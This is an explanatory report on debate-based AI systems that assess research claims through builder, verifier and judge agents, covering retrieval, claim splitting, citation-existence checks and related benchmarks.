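# Debate-based research assessment with a builder, a verifier and a judge: how the systems work and where they fail

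## What the systems are and what each role does

Debate-based research assessment uses several AI agents to decide whether the published literature supports a research claim. One agent, the *builder*, gathers papers and builds the case for the claim. Another, the *verifier*, checks that the papers exist and support what the builder drew from them. The agents argue, and a *judge* then accepts the claim, sends it back for revision or rejects it. Published systems label and divide these roles in many ways, so this report uses these three names throughout.

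### Agents, hallucination and retrieval

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text how to continue any text it receives. An agent is a language model working toward a goal. It reads its input, reasons about it, acts, and continues from the result. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 141 studies, lists planning, memory and tool use among an agent's abilities. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (Tillmann, 2025) gives a web browser and a Python interpreter as examples of tools. Agents generally exchange only text, so a role is often just a written instruction, or prompt. The same model can therefore defend a claim in one session and attack it in another.

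Language models also hallucinate. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe hallucinations as plausible but incorrect statements that a model produces when it is uncertain, instead of admitting the uncertainty. They compare the model to a student in a hard exam, who sometimes earns a mark by guessing but would get none for leaving the answer blank. Most tests of language models are scored the same way, so training and evaluation both favour guessing. Two kinds of hallucination matter most in research assessment: citing a paper that does not exist, and crediting a real paper with a finding it does not contain. The second is harder to catch because the paper's title, authors and year are all correct.

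Retrieval is the usual remedy. Before the model answers, a program searches a database of papers and puts the text it finds into the model's input. This gives the model real documents to cite, but it can still misread them. *Beyond Self-Critique* (Eze, 2026), which introduced the VerifyAgent system, points out that retrieval alone does not guarantee factual consistency. For example, a model given the right abstract can still omit the words "in small samples" from its summary.

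### Why a model tends to confirm its own work

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, argues that a model checks its own answer poorly when its input still contains the instructions, the intermediate reasoning and the answer itself. Song's explanation is that the first answer anchors everything after it, training on human ratings makes the model more inclined to agree, and a long session buries early decisions under later text. This is a hypothesis, since Song did not measure the biases directly. Song proposes opening a new session that contains only the finished text and a request to review it. The revised paper no longer claims that a fresh session beats a single self-review, but it still claims that a fresh session beats a second review in the old one.

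*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) gets closer to the cause by keeping the error the same and changing only who appears to have made it. In Tsui's illustration, the question is what 1 + 1 makes and the wrong answer given is 3. The model corrects the 3 when it appears in the user's message but not when it appears in the model's own reply, so in the second case it fails to use knowledge it has. Tsui traces this to training data. Ordinary sets of example conversations contain hardly any answers that correct themselves, whereas the data used to train "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, contains many. This makes self-confirmation a product of training, and it can vary a good deal from model to model.

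Handing the review to a second agent removes the cue that the text is the model's own, but two copies of one model still share the same tendencies. Eze calls a debate between such copies "self-critique with theatrics", and VerifyAgent itself runs every debating role on one model. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, makes the more general point that self-critique, search and memory do not by themselves guarantee that anyone has independently checked a claim or a citation.

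### Two origins of debate

The word "debate" came into AI research twice, with different meanings.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a game for supervising AI systems whose work is too complicated for people to judge directly. Two agents see a question, each states an answer, they take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, and the agents learn by playing against copies of themselves. The proposal depends on the empirical claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

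"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. Each opponent has an incentive to pick their strongest point, and the judge follows the single line of argument that results instead of reviewing every consideration about Alaska and Bali. The judge only has to assess where that line ends.

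Complexity theory gives some support for the hope that debate can help a judge settle harder questions than it could alone. Let *H* be a judge that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question *q*. Alone, *H* can settle the questions in the class P. If one agent may offer a statement *x* for *H* to check, the answer is yes when ∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*) = 1, which gives the class NP. If an opponent may then reply with any *y*, the condition becomes ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1, so some statement must survive every possible reply. Each further turn adds a quantifier. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the game reaches PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can decide with a polynomial amount of memory. The result assumes optimal play, and Irving and colleagues offer it only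 as an analogy.

A counting example shows how a weak judge can manage this. Alice states how many primes there are below some enormous number and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false too, and Bob says which. They keep halving until they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether that number is prime. Splitting a research claim into small statements also gives the judge something small to check, although Eze credits that step to work on fact-checking.

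According to the 2018 paper, when the material is too large for the judge to read, the agents may reveal parts of it, but debate works only if they cannot falsify those parts. This condition is very important for research assessment because the revealed parts in a debate about the literature are citations and quoted passages, and language models can invent both. They must therefore be checked before the judge considers the arguments.

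In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) aimed to get better answers out of an existing model. Several copies of the model answer a question separately. Each copy then sees the other copies' answers and is asked to use them to update its own, and this repeats for a set number of rounds. There are no opposing sides and no judge, and the final answer is whatever the copies converge on. In one example, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy works out 175 + 140 + 280 = 595. The other makes a mistake with the rubies and gets 225. After reading the correct solution it changes its answer to 560, and a round later to 595. Du and colleagues acknowledge that convergence isn't guaranteed in principle, but they found the copies rather "agreeable", which helps when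 the majority is right.

Systems that assess research claims mix the two. From Irving and colleagues they take opposed roles and a judge who decides without taking a side. From Du and colleagues they take the machinery: ready-made models, steered by prompts alone, at the moment of answering, often with rounds in which agents read one another and revise. What they leave out is the part that was supposed to produce honesty. A model with a prompt to be sceptical gains nothing by winning, and in VerifyAgent the judge runs on the same model as the debaters. The theoretical case from 2018 therefore lends these systems little support, and they have to stand on measurements of their own. (The oversight tradition continues separately, now with language models as judges, in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026).)

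There is no agreed definition of debate. Motger and colleagues compare early definitions, which differ on whether the agents must reach consensus and whether a judge presides. In their own survey, they define debate as at least two AI agents working on the same task, with the ability to present opposing arguments over several rounds. They exclude self-reflection by a single agent and one-way feedback. Some systems described as debate would probably not meet this definition.

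### Builder, verifier and judge

The builder receives a claim and either a search tool or a fixed set of papers. It passes on a list of sub-claims, each small enough to check on its own, and a set of evidence links. Each link ties one sub-claim to a passage in a named source. The builder also answers objections, and rewrites the claim if the judge sends it back.

The verifier receives the builder's list and, ideally, the sources themselves. It runs an existence check to determine whether a cited work is real and its bibliographic details are right, and a support check to determine whether the cited passage backs the sentence that cites it. It then passes on the result for each link, along with any objections to the reasoning. In *MAVEN* (2026), a system in which agents review a draft, the Skeptic's prompt calls for questions about figures and their context, contradictions, and causes that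 the draft may have oversimplified. A verifier is only useful if it does its own checking. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* uses the term "frame inheritance" for cases where a judge or critic accepts the proposer's framing and checks the answer against that framing instead of against the original problem.

The judge receives the checks and arguments and returns a verdict. It need not be a language model. Tillmann finds that debate systems mostly decide by majority vote, by consensus or through a designated judge, and all three perform the judge's function.

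Two other designs are useful comparisons for VerifyAgent. *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate framework for essay scoring, mathematics and factual questions. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) studies a panel of three agents, all running on GPT-5.5 Chat, that decides whether supplied evidence supports a claim.

| Function | VerifyAgent (Eze) | *The Confident Liar* (Keramati and colleagues) | GPT-5.5 panel (Ji) |
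|---|---|---|---|
| Builder | Retrieval Agent, Belief Builder, Advocate | Constructor | Advocate (defends only) |
| Verifier | Skeptic, plus an automatic support check | Auditor | Skeptic, Domain expert |
| Judge | Arbitrator | Synthesizer | Fixed rules applied to the agents' votes |

The rows describe functions, and some systems do not match them exactly. VerifyAgent splits the builder's work among three agents and keeps the result as a record that links statements to passages from abstracts. Its support check runs only after the debate has ended, so the Arbitrator rules without it. In Ji's panel every agent votes, so the Skeptic and the Domain expert perform part of the judge's function as well as the verifier's, and the Advocate votes on the claim it defends. Systems often give one agent two functions, but this brings back some of the self-confirmation that separate roles were meant to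 prevent.

Of these systems, only VerifyAgent searches for papers. Ji's system receives both the claim and the evidence, and the agents of Keramati and colleagues work from the text or passages they are given. Keramati and colleagues also use an "LLM-as-judge" to grade the quality of the agents' reasoning. Unlike the judge in the table, it has no part in choosing the answer.

The systems also differ in how much their agents debate. Ji's agents first answer alone, then read one another's arguments and answer again. In *The Confident Liar*, the Auditor reads the Constructor's output, but the Constructor never replies. VerifyAgent's Advocate and Skeptic ordinarily work without seeing each other's output, and only the Arbitrator considers both positions. On a strict reading of the definition that Motger and colleagues use, Ji's panel is the clearest case of debate in the table.

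### One claim through a run

Take the claim "Debate between language models makes their factual answers more accurate." The builder receives this sentence and a search tool. The sentence packs several assertions together, and a careful builder would separate them:

1. Language models that exchange and revise answers get more factual questions right than one model answering once.
2. The exchange itself causes the gain, and not merely the larger number of answers that several agents produce.
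3. The gain holds for language models and factual questions in general.

The second sub-claim comes from the word "makes", and the third from the fact that the sentence states no limit. A search would very likely return the 2023 paper by Du and colleagues near the top, since its title almost restates the claim. According to its abstract, the approach "improves the factual validity of generated content". The builder attaches that passage to the first sub-claim as an evidence link, though a hasty builder would attach it to all three.

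The verifier receives the sub-claims and links, and first confirms that the paper exists and that its authors, title and year match. It then checks whether the passage supports each sub-claim. The passage supports the first, at least for the procedure that Du and colleagues used, but not the second. On the factual tasks, they compared debate with a single agent and with a single agent that reflects on its own answer, but not with a majority vote among agents that never read one another's answers, a comparison they ran only on the reasoning tasks. The third sub-claim has even less support, because the factual tasks were biographies of computer scientists, multiple-choice exam questions and the validity of chess moves, and nearly all the experiments used a ChatGPT model of the time. The verifier returns these objections to the builder, which can look for further studies or concede the point.

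The judge receives the sub-claims, the links, the outcomes of the checks, the objections and the replies. Its verdict describes how well the evidence supports the claim, which is not quite the same as whether the claim is true. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) defines its verdicts in terms of evidence. "Support" means that the retrieved evidence, taken at face value, is enough to conclude that the claim is true or highly likely to be. "Refute" means that there is evidence against the claim, or that a thorough search finds nothing in its favour. "Uncertain" applies when support is partial and has real caveats, or when comparable sources disagree.

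For the running claim, *accept* would mean that the passages support all three sub-claims as worded, including the causal one and the general one. *Revise* would mean that the judge asks the builder to narrow the sentence to what the evidence covers, perhaps to "Copies of one 2023 chat model that exchanged answers did better on certain factual tasks than a single copy did." A careful judge should choose *revise* if the builder's only evidence is the paper by Du and colleagues. Under the definitions above, a partly supported claim would only be marked uncertain, whereas *revise* also tells the builder what to change.

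*Reject* would follow if sound studies contradicted the claim, or if a thorough search found nothing to support it. A bare "reject" does not show which of these happened, although the claim is probably false in the first case and may simply be untested in the second. An invented citation disqualifies the evidence link but not the claim, which can still be true, so the builder has to search again.

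## The builder: turning a claim and its papers into a record that can be checked

Every later agent works from the builder's record, so a mistake at this stage can affect all their work. VerifyAgent is a useful example because Eze describes it step by step.

### Finding the papers

VerifyAgent's Retrieval Agent turns the claim into queries and sends them to Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, and arXiv, an archive of preprints. If a query returns few papers, or papers that closely resemble one another, the agent rewords it and searches again.

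It then removes duplicates. An embedding model converts each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors *u* and *v* is (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖), which equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. VerifyAgent treats two papers as duplicates when their similarity reaches 0.92. This helps stop the preprint and journal version of one study from counting as two pieces of evidence. But a replication often has an abstract much like the original's, apart from the result, and Eze does not measure how often the filter discards replications.

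The wording of the queries probably matters more. In *Chained Prompting for Better Systematic Review Search Strategies* (2026), a language model wrote searches for 81 medical reviews whose included studies were already known. The searches found 62% of those studies on average, but 35 searches found every study and 18 found none. A better prompt for extracting the elements of the review question raised the average to 87% and left only three searches that found none. An empty result can therefore come from a badly worded query, and a judge that counts "nothing found" against a claim would then reject the claim for no good reason.

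Even careful searches miss papers that use different words. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) describes a search that its authors revised repeatedly against papers they already knew to be relevant. It still missed about one in seven, mostly papers that avoid the field's standard terms and older papers on model architecture. The builder faces the same problem with the causal part of the running claim about debate, because checking it requires studies of majority voting, which may not contain the word "debate".

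One remedy is to follow bibliographies. Sahu, Charlin and Pal (2026), in *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation*, tried to recover the reference lists of 250 computer science papers. Keyword search of arXiv, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar found less than 20% of the references. Following the bibliographies of the retrieved papers raised this to more than 80%, in candidate lists of up to 10,000 papers. However, their system started from the full text of a paper, while VerifyAgent starts from one sentence. Bibliographies also list only earlier work, so a builder that starts from a 2023 paper will not reach a 2026 refutation this way.

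The builder is also limited by which papers it can access. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) asked five AI tools, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, to find articles containing the phrase "Spanish plume", a weather pattern. A systematic search by hand had already found 102. The best tool found 42, and all five together found 57. When the researchers logged two of the tools in to a university library, their totals rose from 42 to 82 and from 15 to 79. The test is harsh because most of the articles mention the phrase only in passing, but a builder often needs details like that, such as a comparison with majority voting that may appear in one table but not in the abstract. Web of Science, which indexes titles, abstracts and keywords, returned 11 results for the phrase, while Google Scholar, which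 searches full text, returned 183.

If the Retrieval Agent misses a paper, the debate cannot recover it. After each round, VerifyAgent sends the revised record back to the debaters, not to the Retrieval Agent, so a Skeptic may suspect that contrary evidence exists but have no way to retrieve it.

### Ranking them

VerifyAgent ranks the remaining papers by citation count. Citations take years to accumulate, so this favours older work. For the running claim, the 2023 paper by Du and colleagues would rank far above a failed replication from last month, even if the replication were larger and used better models.

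*Local Citation Recommendation Without Graph Signals* (2026) tested a milder version of the idea by blending the logarithm of each paper's citation count into the ranking of a system that finds the papers cited in review articles. This generally made the results worse at every weight tested. Blending in recency also generally made them worse, so simply preferring new papers is not a solution.

Language models may add their own bias towards older papers. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) compared the citations that models and human authors choose, and found that five of six models favoured older papers most strongly when citing work that contrasts with the point being made. For those five, the gap was between about 1.5 and 3 years, and it was statistically significant for four. The ranking rule and this bias both make a builder more likely to miss recent counter-evidence, which is the evidence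 it most needs.

Another option is to rank papers by their relevance to the claim. Sahu and colleagues compared ranking by embedding similarity with ranking by debate, in which a language model argues for and against including each paper before scoring it. The top 1,000 papers included 52% of the references when ranked by embeddings and 40% when ranked by debate, although the debate's list covered a wider range of topics.

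### Splitting the claim and attaching evidence

A Belief Builder then turns the papers into what Eze calls a belief state. Each entry contains a small claim, a confidence, links to evidence and one of four statuses: supported, contested, refuted or unknown. Each link identifies the paper, repeats the claim, gives the paper's stance towards it and quotes a 120-character snippet from the abstract.

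Splitting a claim matters because a checker can accept the whole claim when one part is false. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives the example of a claim that a gene variant, APOE4, increases the production of one protein, increases changes to another, and causes certain neurons to degenerate. The first two parts were right and the third was wrong. A checker marked the whole sentence as supported, but refuted the third part when it received the three separately. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports the same failure in its error analysis. When the splitting step did not split a compound statement, the verifier accepted the statement on partial evidence.

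Earlier, we split the running claim, "Debate between language models makes their factual answers more accurate", into three parts. The third part, that the gain holds in general, is still too broad to check, so we split it into five sub-claims. The record below is an invented example, including its studies, statuses and confidences.

| | Sub-claim | Status | Confidence | Invented evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
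| 1 | Copies of a model that exchange answers get more factual questions right than one copy answering once. | Supported | 0.85 | Four studies find a gain |
| 2 | They also get more right than a majority vote among equally many copies working alone. | Contested | 0.60 | Two studies find a gain, two find none |
| 3 | The gain holds for the strongest current models. | Unknown | 0.70 | All the studies used older models |
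| 4 | The gain holds in specialist fields such as medicine. | Unknown | 0.55 | One abstract mentions medicine but gives no result |
| 5 | The gain holds even when most copies start with a wrong answer. | Refuted | 0.80 | In two studies the wrong majority won over the others |

Each confidence value applies to the status, not to the sub-claim. The 0.80 in the last row means the sub-claim is probably false, and the 0.70 in the third row means the papers found probably don't settle the matter. Averaging the column would therefore produce a meaningless number.

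Splitting a claim into sub-claims does little good unless the builder finds the right passage for each one and somebody judges the parts correctly. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) had the model Qwen3-14B judge complex rumours from Twitter. They scored it with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. The model scored 0.56 on whole claims and 0.63 when each sub-claim came with its own passage and a correct label from a human annotator. When the model instead received the same block of evidence under every sub-claim, the gain was much smaller and may have been chance. Without the labels, the model scored slightly lower than it had on whole claims, even with well-matched passages.

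VerifyAgent enforces only part of this. If a supported claim has an empty snippet, the system rejects the record and generates it again, up to three times. In Eze's tests, 2.6% of snippets were still empty because the retries had filled the model's context window. Nearly every supported claim therefore has a snippet, but VerifyAgent does not check whether the snippet supports the claim until after the debate. Eze states the rule only for supported claims, so a refuted claim could apparently enter the record with an empty snippet.

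A paper can also be real, accessible and on the right subject but contain almost nothing about the claim. Al Kalbani and colleagues gave three tools the full text of all 102 articles. The tools correctly identified the 18 that discuss the Spanish plume in substance, but they also misclassified 40% to 79% of the passing mentions as substantive.

### What an abstract leaves out

A 120-character snippet holds about one short sentence. It would include the finding but cut off the condition in this invented sentence from an abstract: "Across six question sets, debate between copies of one model improved factual accuracy over a single answer, but only when the first answers disagreed."

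The abstract as a whole can mislead in the same direction. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) used the model GPT-OSS 120B to rate how strongly articles in eight journals state their main result. In six of the journals, the discussion section was more cautious than the abstract. All eight journals belong to one publisher and only one model did the rating, but human readers have found a similar problem. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that human audits found misleading presentation in 47% to 71% of the abstracts of clinical trials that had failed to confirm their hypothesis. A builder that reads only abstracts would mistake many of these trials for successful ones.

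Reading every paper in full is expensive and may bring little benefit. *Affinage* (2026) describes a system that summarises the literature on individual genes. Using full text yielded 16% more findings, but the reading step cost about 15 times as much, and a judging model showed no clear preference for the resulting summaries. (The system could obtain the full text of only about 46% of the papers.) In *DeepSciVerify*, Sadeghi, Khajavi and colleagues (2026) use the full text only when the abstract leaves a claim undecided. The abstract settled 67% of cases, and the two-step procedure scored 4.5 points higher than the best checker that used abstracts alone, on a small test set of 91 items. This result is more relevant to a builder, which has to test particular sentences, including their limits, whereas *Affinage* collects papers' main findings, which abstracts usually state.

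### How much VerifyAgent resolved

Eze ran VerifyAgent and its comparison systems on 40 research hypotheses, half about language model reasoning and half about groups of agents, using DeepSeek-R1-32B for every role. The systems resolved only 12.5% to 18.8% of the claims that began as unknown. Eze considers this unsurprising because abstracts report conditional findings and seldom confirm or deny a claim outright, the model answers cautiously when evidence conflicts, and researchers disagree about several of the hypotheses.

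All three are plausible, but the experiment does not separate them from one another or from failures of search and ranking. Eze also had no agreed set of correct verdicts. Some of the "unknown" verdicts may be sound judgements about unsettled questions, while in other cases the answer may have been in the body of a paper when the system read only the abstract. Eze suggests that stronger models might resolve more, but they would still be limited to the same abstracts.

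Akhter and colleagues argue that an "unverified" label on a sub-claim does less damage to the final verdict than a wrong label. Their figures support this only weakly. When each sub-claim had its own evidence, a predictor that abstained on 35% of sub-claims led to slightly worse final verdicts than one that abstained on 16%.

### Where errors enter as notes are passed on

VerifyAgent and "deep research" systems both divide the builder's work among agents. Deep research systems search the web and write long reports with citations. Typically, a searcher condenses web pages, a researcher writes notes from the results, and an orchestrator assembles the notes into a report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to find which agent introduced an error.

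Their method checks each agent's output only against the input that agent received, and assumes the input was correct. For each sentence, a language model looks for passages in the input that support it. If the passages don't fully support the sentence, the agent has hallucinated. If they do, the method discards the passages that have no citation and checks again. If the remaining passages no longer fully support the sentence, the agent relied on uncited material. Finally, the method compares the citations on the sentence with those on the supporting passages to see whether the agent dropped some or all of them. To trace an error in the finished report, the method starts with the orchestrator. If the orchestrator handled the sentence correctly, the method moves to the agent that supplied the supporting passage, and so on back to the original web page. On 50 sentences, the automatic labels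 matched human annotators' labels 76% of the time.

Hirsch and colleagues applied this method to three open-source systems. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 71% of the sampled sentences in the researcher's notes contained a mistake, compared with 31% of the orchestrator's. Yet 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports originated with the orchestrator, partly because many faulty notes never reach the report. The method also traces each error backward and stops at the first faulty agent, so when both the orchestrator and the researcher have mishandled a sentence, it attributes the error only to the orchestrator.

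Hallucinations made up 79% of the errors in the AI-Q researcher's notes but only about 31% of those in the final reports, where the rest were missing or incomplete citations. This difference may have more to do with the models than with the order of the agents. AI-Q ran its orchestrator on GPT-5.2 and its researcher on a much smaller model. In TrajectoryKit, which ran every agent on the small model gpt-oss-20b, hallucinations made up 95% of the errors in the final reports.

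Some errors pass through several agents that do nothing wrong by this test. In one AI-Q run, the searcher summarised articles about a new US Space Force office and added a commitment to share tracking data that was in none of them. The researcher copied the commitment and attached the articles' URLs, and the orchestrator put both into the report. In another run, the researcher invented options for a software command, and the orchestrator reworded them as a vague general statement, which is harder to catch than the specific options.

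Agents that handled one document at a time produced the most reliable material. Only 3.8% of the snippets that AI-Q took from single pages had lost important context, while 62% of the sentences in its summaries of several pages contained a mistake. When Hirsch and colleagues gave the orchestrator those snippets instead of the researcher's notes, the share of claims supported by their citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. A one-sentence instruction not to use uncited information worked about as well. Each figure has a standard error of three to four points, so the improvement is not certain, but it supports VerifyAgent's practice of keeping a verbatim passage from a single source. The problems with VerifyAgent's snippets are their length and that they come only from abstracts.

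### Revising the claim

If the judge returns a verdict of *revise*, the builder has four main ways to repair the record, and the invented example needs all of them:

- **Narrowing** limits the claim to what the studies covered. The evidence for sub-claims 3 and 4 is missing, so the builder restricts the claim to older models and general-knowledge questions.
- **Qualifying** adds a condition. Sub-claim 5 is false as it stands, but it shows where the gain disappears.
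- **Re-citing** replaces a bad link and leaves the wording alone. If one of the four studies behind sub-claim 1 turns out to be about arithmetic, the builder looks for another study of factual questions.
- **Dropping** removes a sub-claim. The evidence on sub-claim 2 is split, so the builder gives up the word "makes", and with it the assertion that the exchange causes the gain.

The revised claim might read, "In studies of older models on general-knowledge questions, copies that exchanged answers scored higher than a single copy, unless most of them started out wrong." This is much easier to defend than the original but much less interesting. A builder could get nearly any claim accepted by narrowing it enough, so the record should keep the original wording and the reason for each change. Otherwise, readers may think the broad claim was accepted when only the narrow one was.

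VerifyAgent's revision step asks the human researcher about contested and unknown claims and the Skeptic's main objections, then updates the record with the replies. In Eze's benchmark, a program replaced the researcher and answered every question by saying it had no additional context. The first update changed nothing in 36 of 40 runs. The experiments therefore show very little about how well revision works when new evidence arrives.

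More checking does not always improve the work under revision. *When Verification Hurts* (Yasir, Tithi and colleagues, March 2026) examined tutoring in propositional logic, using 516 partly finished proofs and seven language models. A model playing a student proposed the next step of a proof, and a tutor that knew only the correct step commented on it. In one condition, a judge with the full solution corrected the tutor's feedback before the student revised. Yasir and colleagues report that the judge's corrections helped when the tutor identified the right rule of logic less than 70% of the time. When the tutor did so more than about 85% of the time, the corrections lowered performance by 4 to 6 percentage points, because the judge replaced good feedback with comments that were too abstract to act on.

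The second figure compares the judge with a separate "teacher" that had the full solution and advised the student directly. Compared with the tutor's unverified feedback, adding the judge lowered the student's accuracy by about one point with Gemini 1.5 Pro and raised it by about three with DeepSeek-R1, the only two models in the high-accuracy group. For the four models below 70%, the judge added 15 to 33 points, though it also had a solution that the tutor lacked. Yasir and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to fields with looser rules than logic. A literature review also has no answer key to give the verifier. Still, the finding is a reason for a builder to check an objection against the source before rewriting a sub-claim that may already be sound.

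## The verifier's first check: does the cited work exist?

Every evidence link in the builder's record names a source, and the verifier first checks that the source exists. A program can do most of this by looking up the reference. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the paper may not exist or the database may not list it. A verifier that mistakes an unlisted paper for a nonexistent one will throw out good evidence.

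### How fabricated references arise

According to *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a language model writing a reference from memory combines author names, title words and venues that often occur together in a field. An invented machine learning paper might list Vaswani as an author and NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, as the venue. References follow rigid formats, so the invented ones look just like real ones.

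Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for references in four fields and searched for each reference in three databases. The share of references with no convincing match ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. All ten models did worse when the prompt asked for "recent and influential" works than when it asked for "seminal and foundational" ones, probably because famous older papers appear many times in the training data. The rates are slightly too high, since a model with web search judged 8 of 75 supposedly invented references to be real. When Naser asked about the same topics without requesting references, the models gave none in 3,030 answers.

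A builder that copies its references from search results should avoid most of these errors. But it can still garble an author list or add a paper from memory.

### How common they are

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv (biology preprints), SSRN (working papers, mostly in social science and law) and PubMed Central (full-text biomedical articles). They searched for each title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly works, and matched 95.1% of the references. They then removed non-academic sources, corrected badly parsed titles and tried Google Scholar.

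Some references still had no match, but that was also true before ChatGPT, because databases have gaps and people make mistakes. Zhao and colleagues therefore counted only the excess over the earlier rate. By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references in bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% in arXiv and 1.91% in SSRN. They estimate that the four collections gained at least 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued. The method cannot show which references a model invented. It probably undercounts them, since a reference with a real title passes even if its other details are wrong.

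Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published a second audit in *The Lancet* in May 2026, covering nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. The share of papers containing a fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026). The team called a reference fabricated only if it appeared in none of four databases, and recorded a real paper with the wrong identifier as a "reference error". They could not determine the cause of the fabrications. Possibilities include deliberate misconduct and paper mills, which sell fake research papers. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected articles, according to a statement from the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the researchers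 works.

The two audits found very different rates of fabricated references. Topaz's team found 4,046 fabrications among 97.1 million references, or about 0.004%, while Zhao and colleagues estimated 0.27% for PubMed Central. Part of the gap exists because the lower figure averages over years when fabrication was rarer. Most of it probably exists because Topaz's team checked only references that carried an identifier, and a paper that does not exist usually has none.

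Zhao and colleagues also found a growing number of works in Google Scholar that seem never to have existed and appear there only because other papers cite them. Their procedure accepted a title if several papers cited it consistently, so a made-up title that many papers had copied would pass. A verifier should therefore look for a record of the work itself, such as the publisher's page, rather than rely on citations to it.

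### An existence check, step by step

Suppose the builder cites the 2023 paper by Du and colleagues for the claim about debate, but writes the last word of the title as "Dialogue" instead of "Debate". *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) describes a rule-based checker, bibtex-updater, that would handle the reference roughly as follows.

The check begins with tests that need no search, such as whether the publication year is in the future. If the reference has a DOI, a permanent code for a publication, the verifier looks it up on doi.org. The result counts against the reference only if doi.org itself rejects the code, not if doi.org forwards the request and the publisher's website then blocks it.

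The checker next searches for the title and first author in Crossref (a large registry of DOIs), DBLP (a computer science bibliography) and Semantic Scholar. It scores every result, with 70% of the weight on the title and 30% on the authors, and keeps the best. Then it compares the result's DOI, title, authors, year and venue with those in the citation, one by one. The comparison has to allow for legitimate differences because, for example, NIPS and NeurIPS are the same conference, and a preprint often appears a year before the published version. The checker has a list of aliases for 17 AI venues, but abbreviated journal names outside that list caused many false alarms.

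Checking the title alone would probably miss the error in the example. Xu and colleagues accept a reference if its title is more than 90% similar to a real one, measured by the number of single-character changes needed to turn one into the other. Changing "Debate" to "Dialogue" takes six changes in a title of 81 characters, so the similarity is 1 − 6/81, or about 93%.

Invented references can also have very convincing titles. Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, tested a tool on 100 confirmed fabrications from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025. The tool finds the closest papers in Semantic Scholar and computes

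*S* = 0.60 × title + 0.25 × authors + 0.15 × journal,

where each similarity runs from 0 to 100. A score of 80 or more means "verified", 60 to 79 means "partial", and anything lower means "likely hallucinated". Take a fake reference with a real paper's title, none of its authors and a journal similarity of 40. It scores 60 + 0 + 6 = 66, or "partial". If the program fails to read the author names, however, it uses the title score in their place. The total becomes 60 + 25 + 6 = 91, and the fake is "verified".

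The tool labelled 66 of the 100 fabricated references "likely hallucinated", 28 "partial" and 6 "verified". It caught most of them through mismatched author names. Author similarity averaged 3.5 out of 100 among the 66, while title similarity averaged 62 across the whole set. Because the test included no real references, it could not measure how often the tool flags them.

The last step is to decide what a failed lookup means. Besides the two explanations already given, the program may have misread the reference, or the database may not have responded. Neralla and colleagues note that when Semantic Scholar limits their requests, the tool sometimes receives no results and gives the reference a score of zero. During Kim and colleagues' evaluation, Semantic Scholar rejected their access key on every request. A checker that treats such failures as missing records will fault the builder for a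 server problem.

A third verdict helps when the evidence neither confirms nor contradicts a citation. The checker in *CiteAnchor* (Tong, Nie and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes a field that contradicts the record from a field that the record leaves out. The checker in *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026) can mark a reference as "potential" when the evidence is insufficient. Given 807 fabricated citations from papers that ICLR 2026 had rejected without review, it flagged 796 as hallucinated and marked the other 11 "potential".

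### Comparing checkers on the same references

HALLMARK is a benchmark of 2,526 references, 1,036 correct and 1,490 with errors. Kim and colleagues made most of the errors by altering real references. They sort the errors into 14 types, and into three tiers by how much work a person needs to find them. A DOI that leads nowhere is in the easy tier, and a correct title with another paper's author list is in the medium tier. The hard tier includes wholly invented references with realistic details, and near misses such as "Attention Is All You Want", which changes one word of the famous title "Attention Is All You Need".

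The table gives results on the 1,119 references in the development set. The detection rate is the share of bad references that a checker flags, and the false positive rate is the share of good references that it flags.

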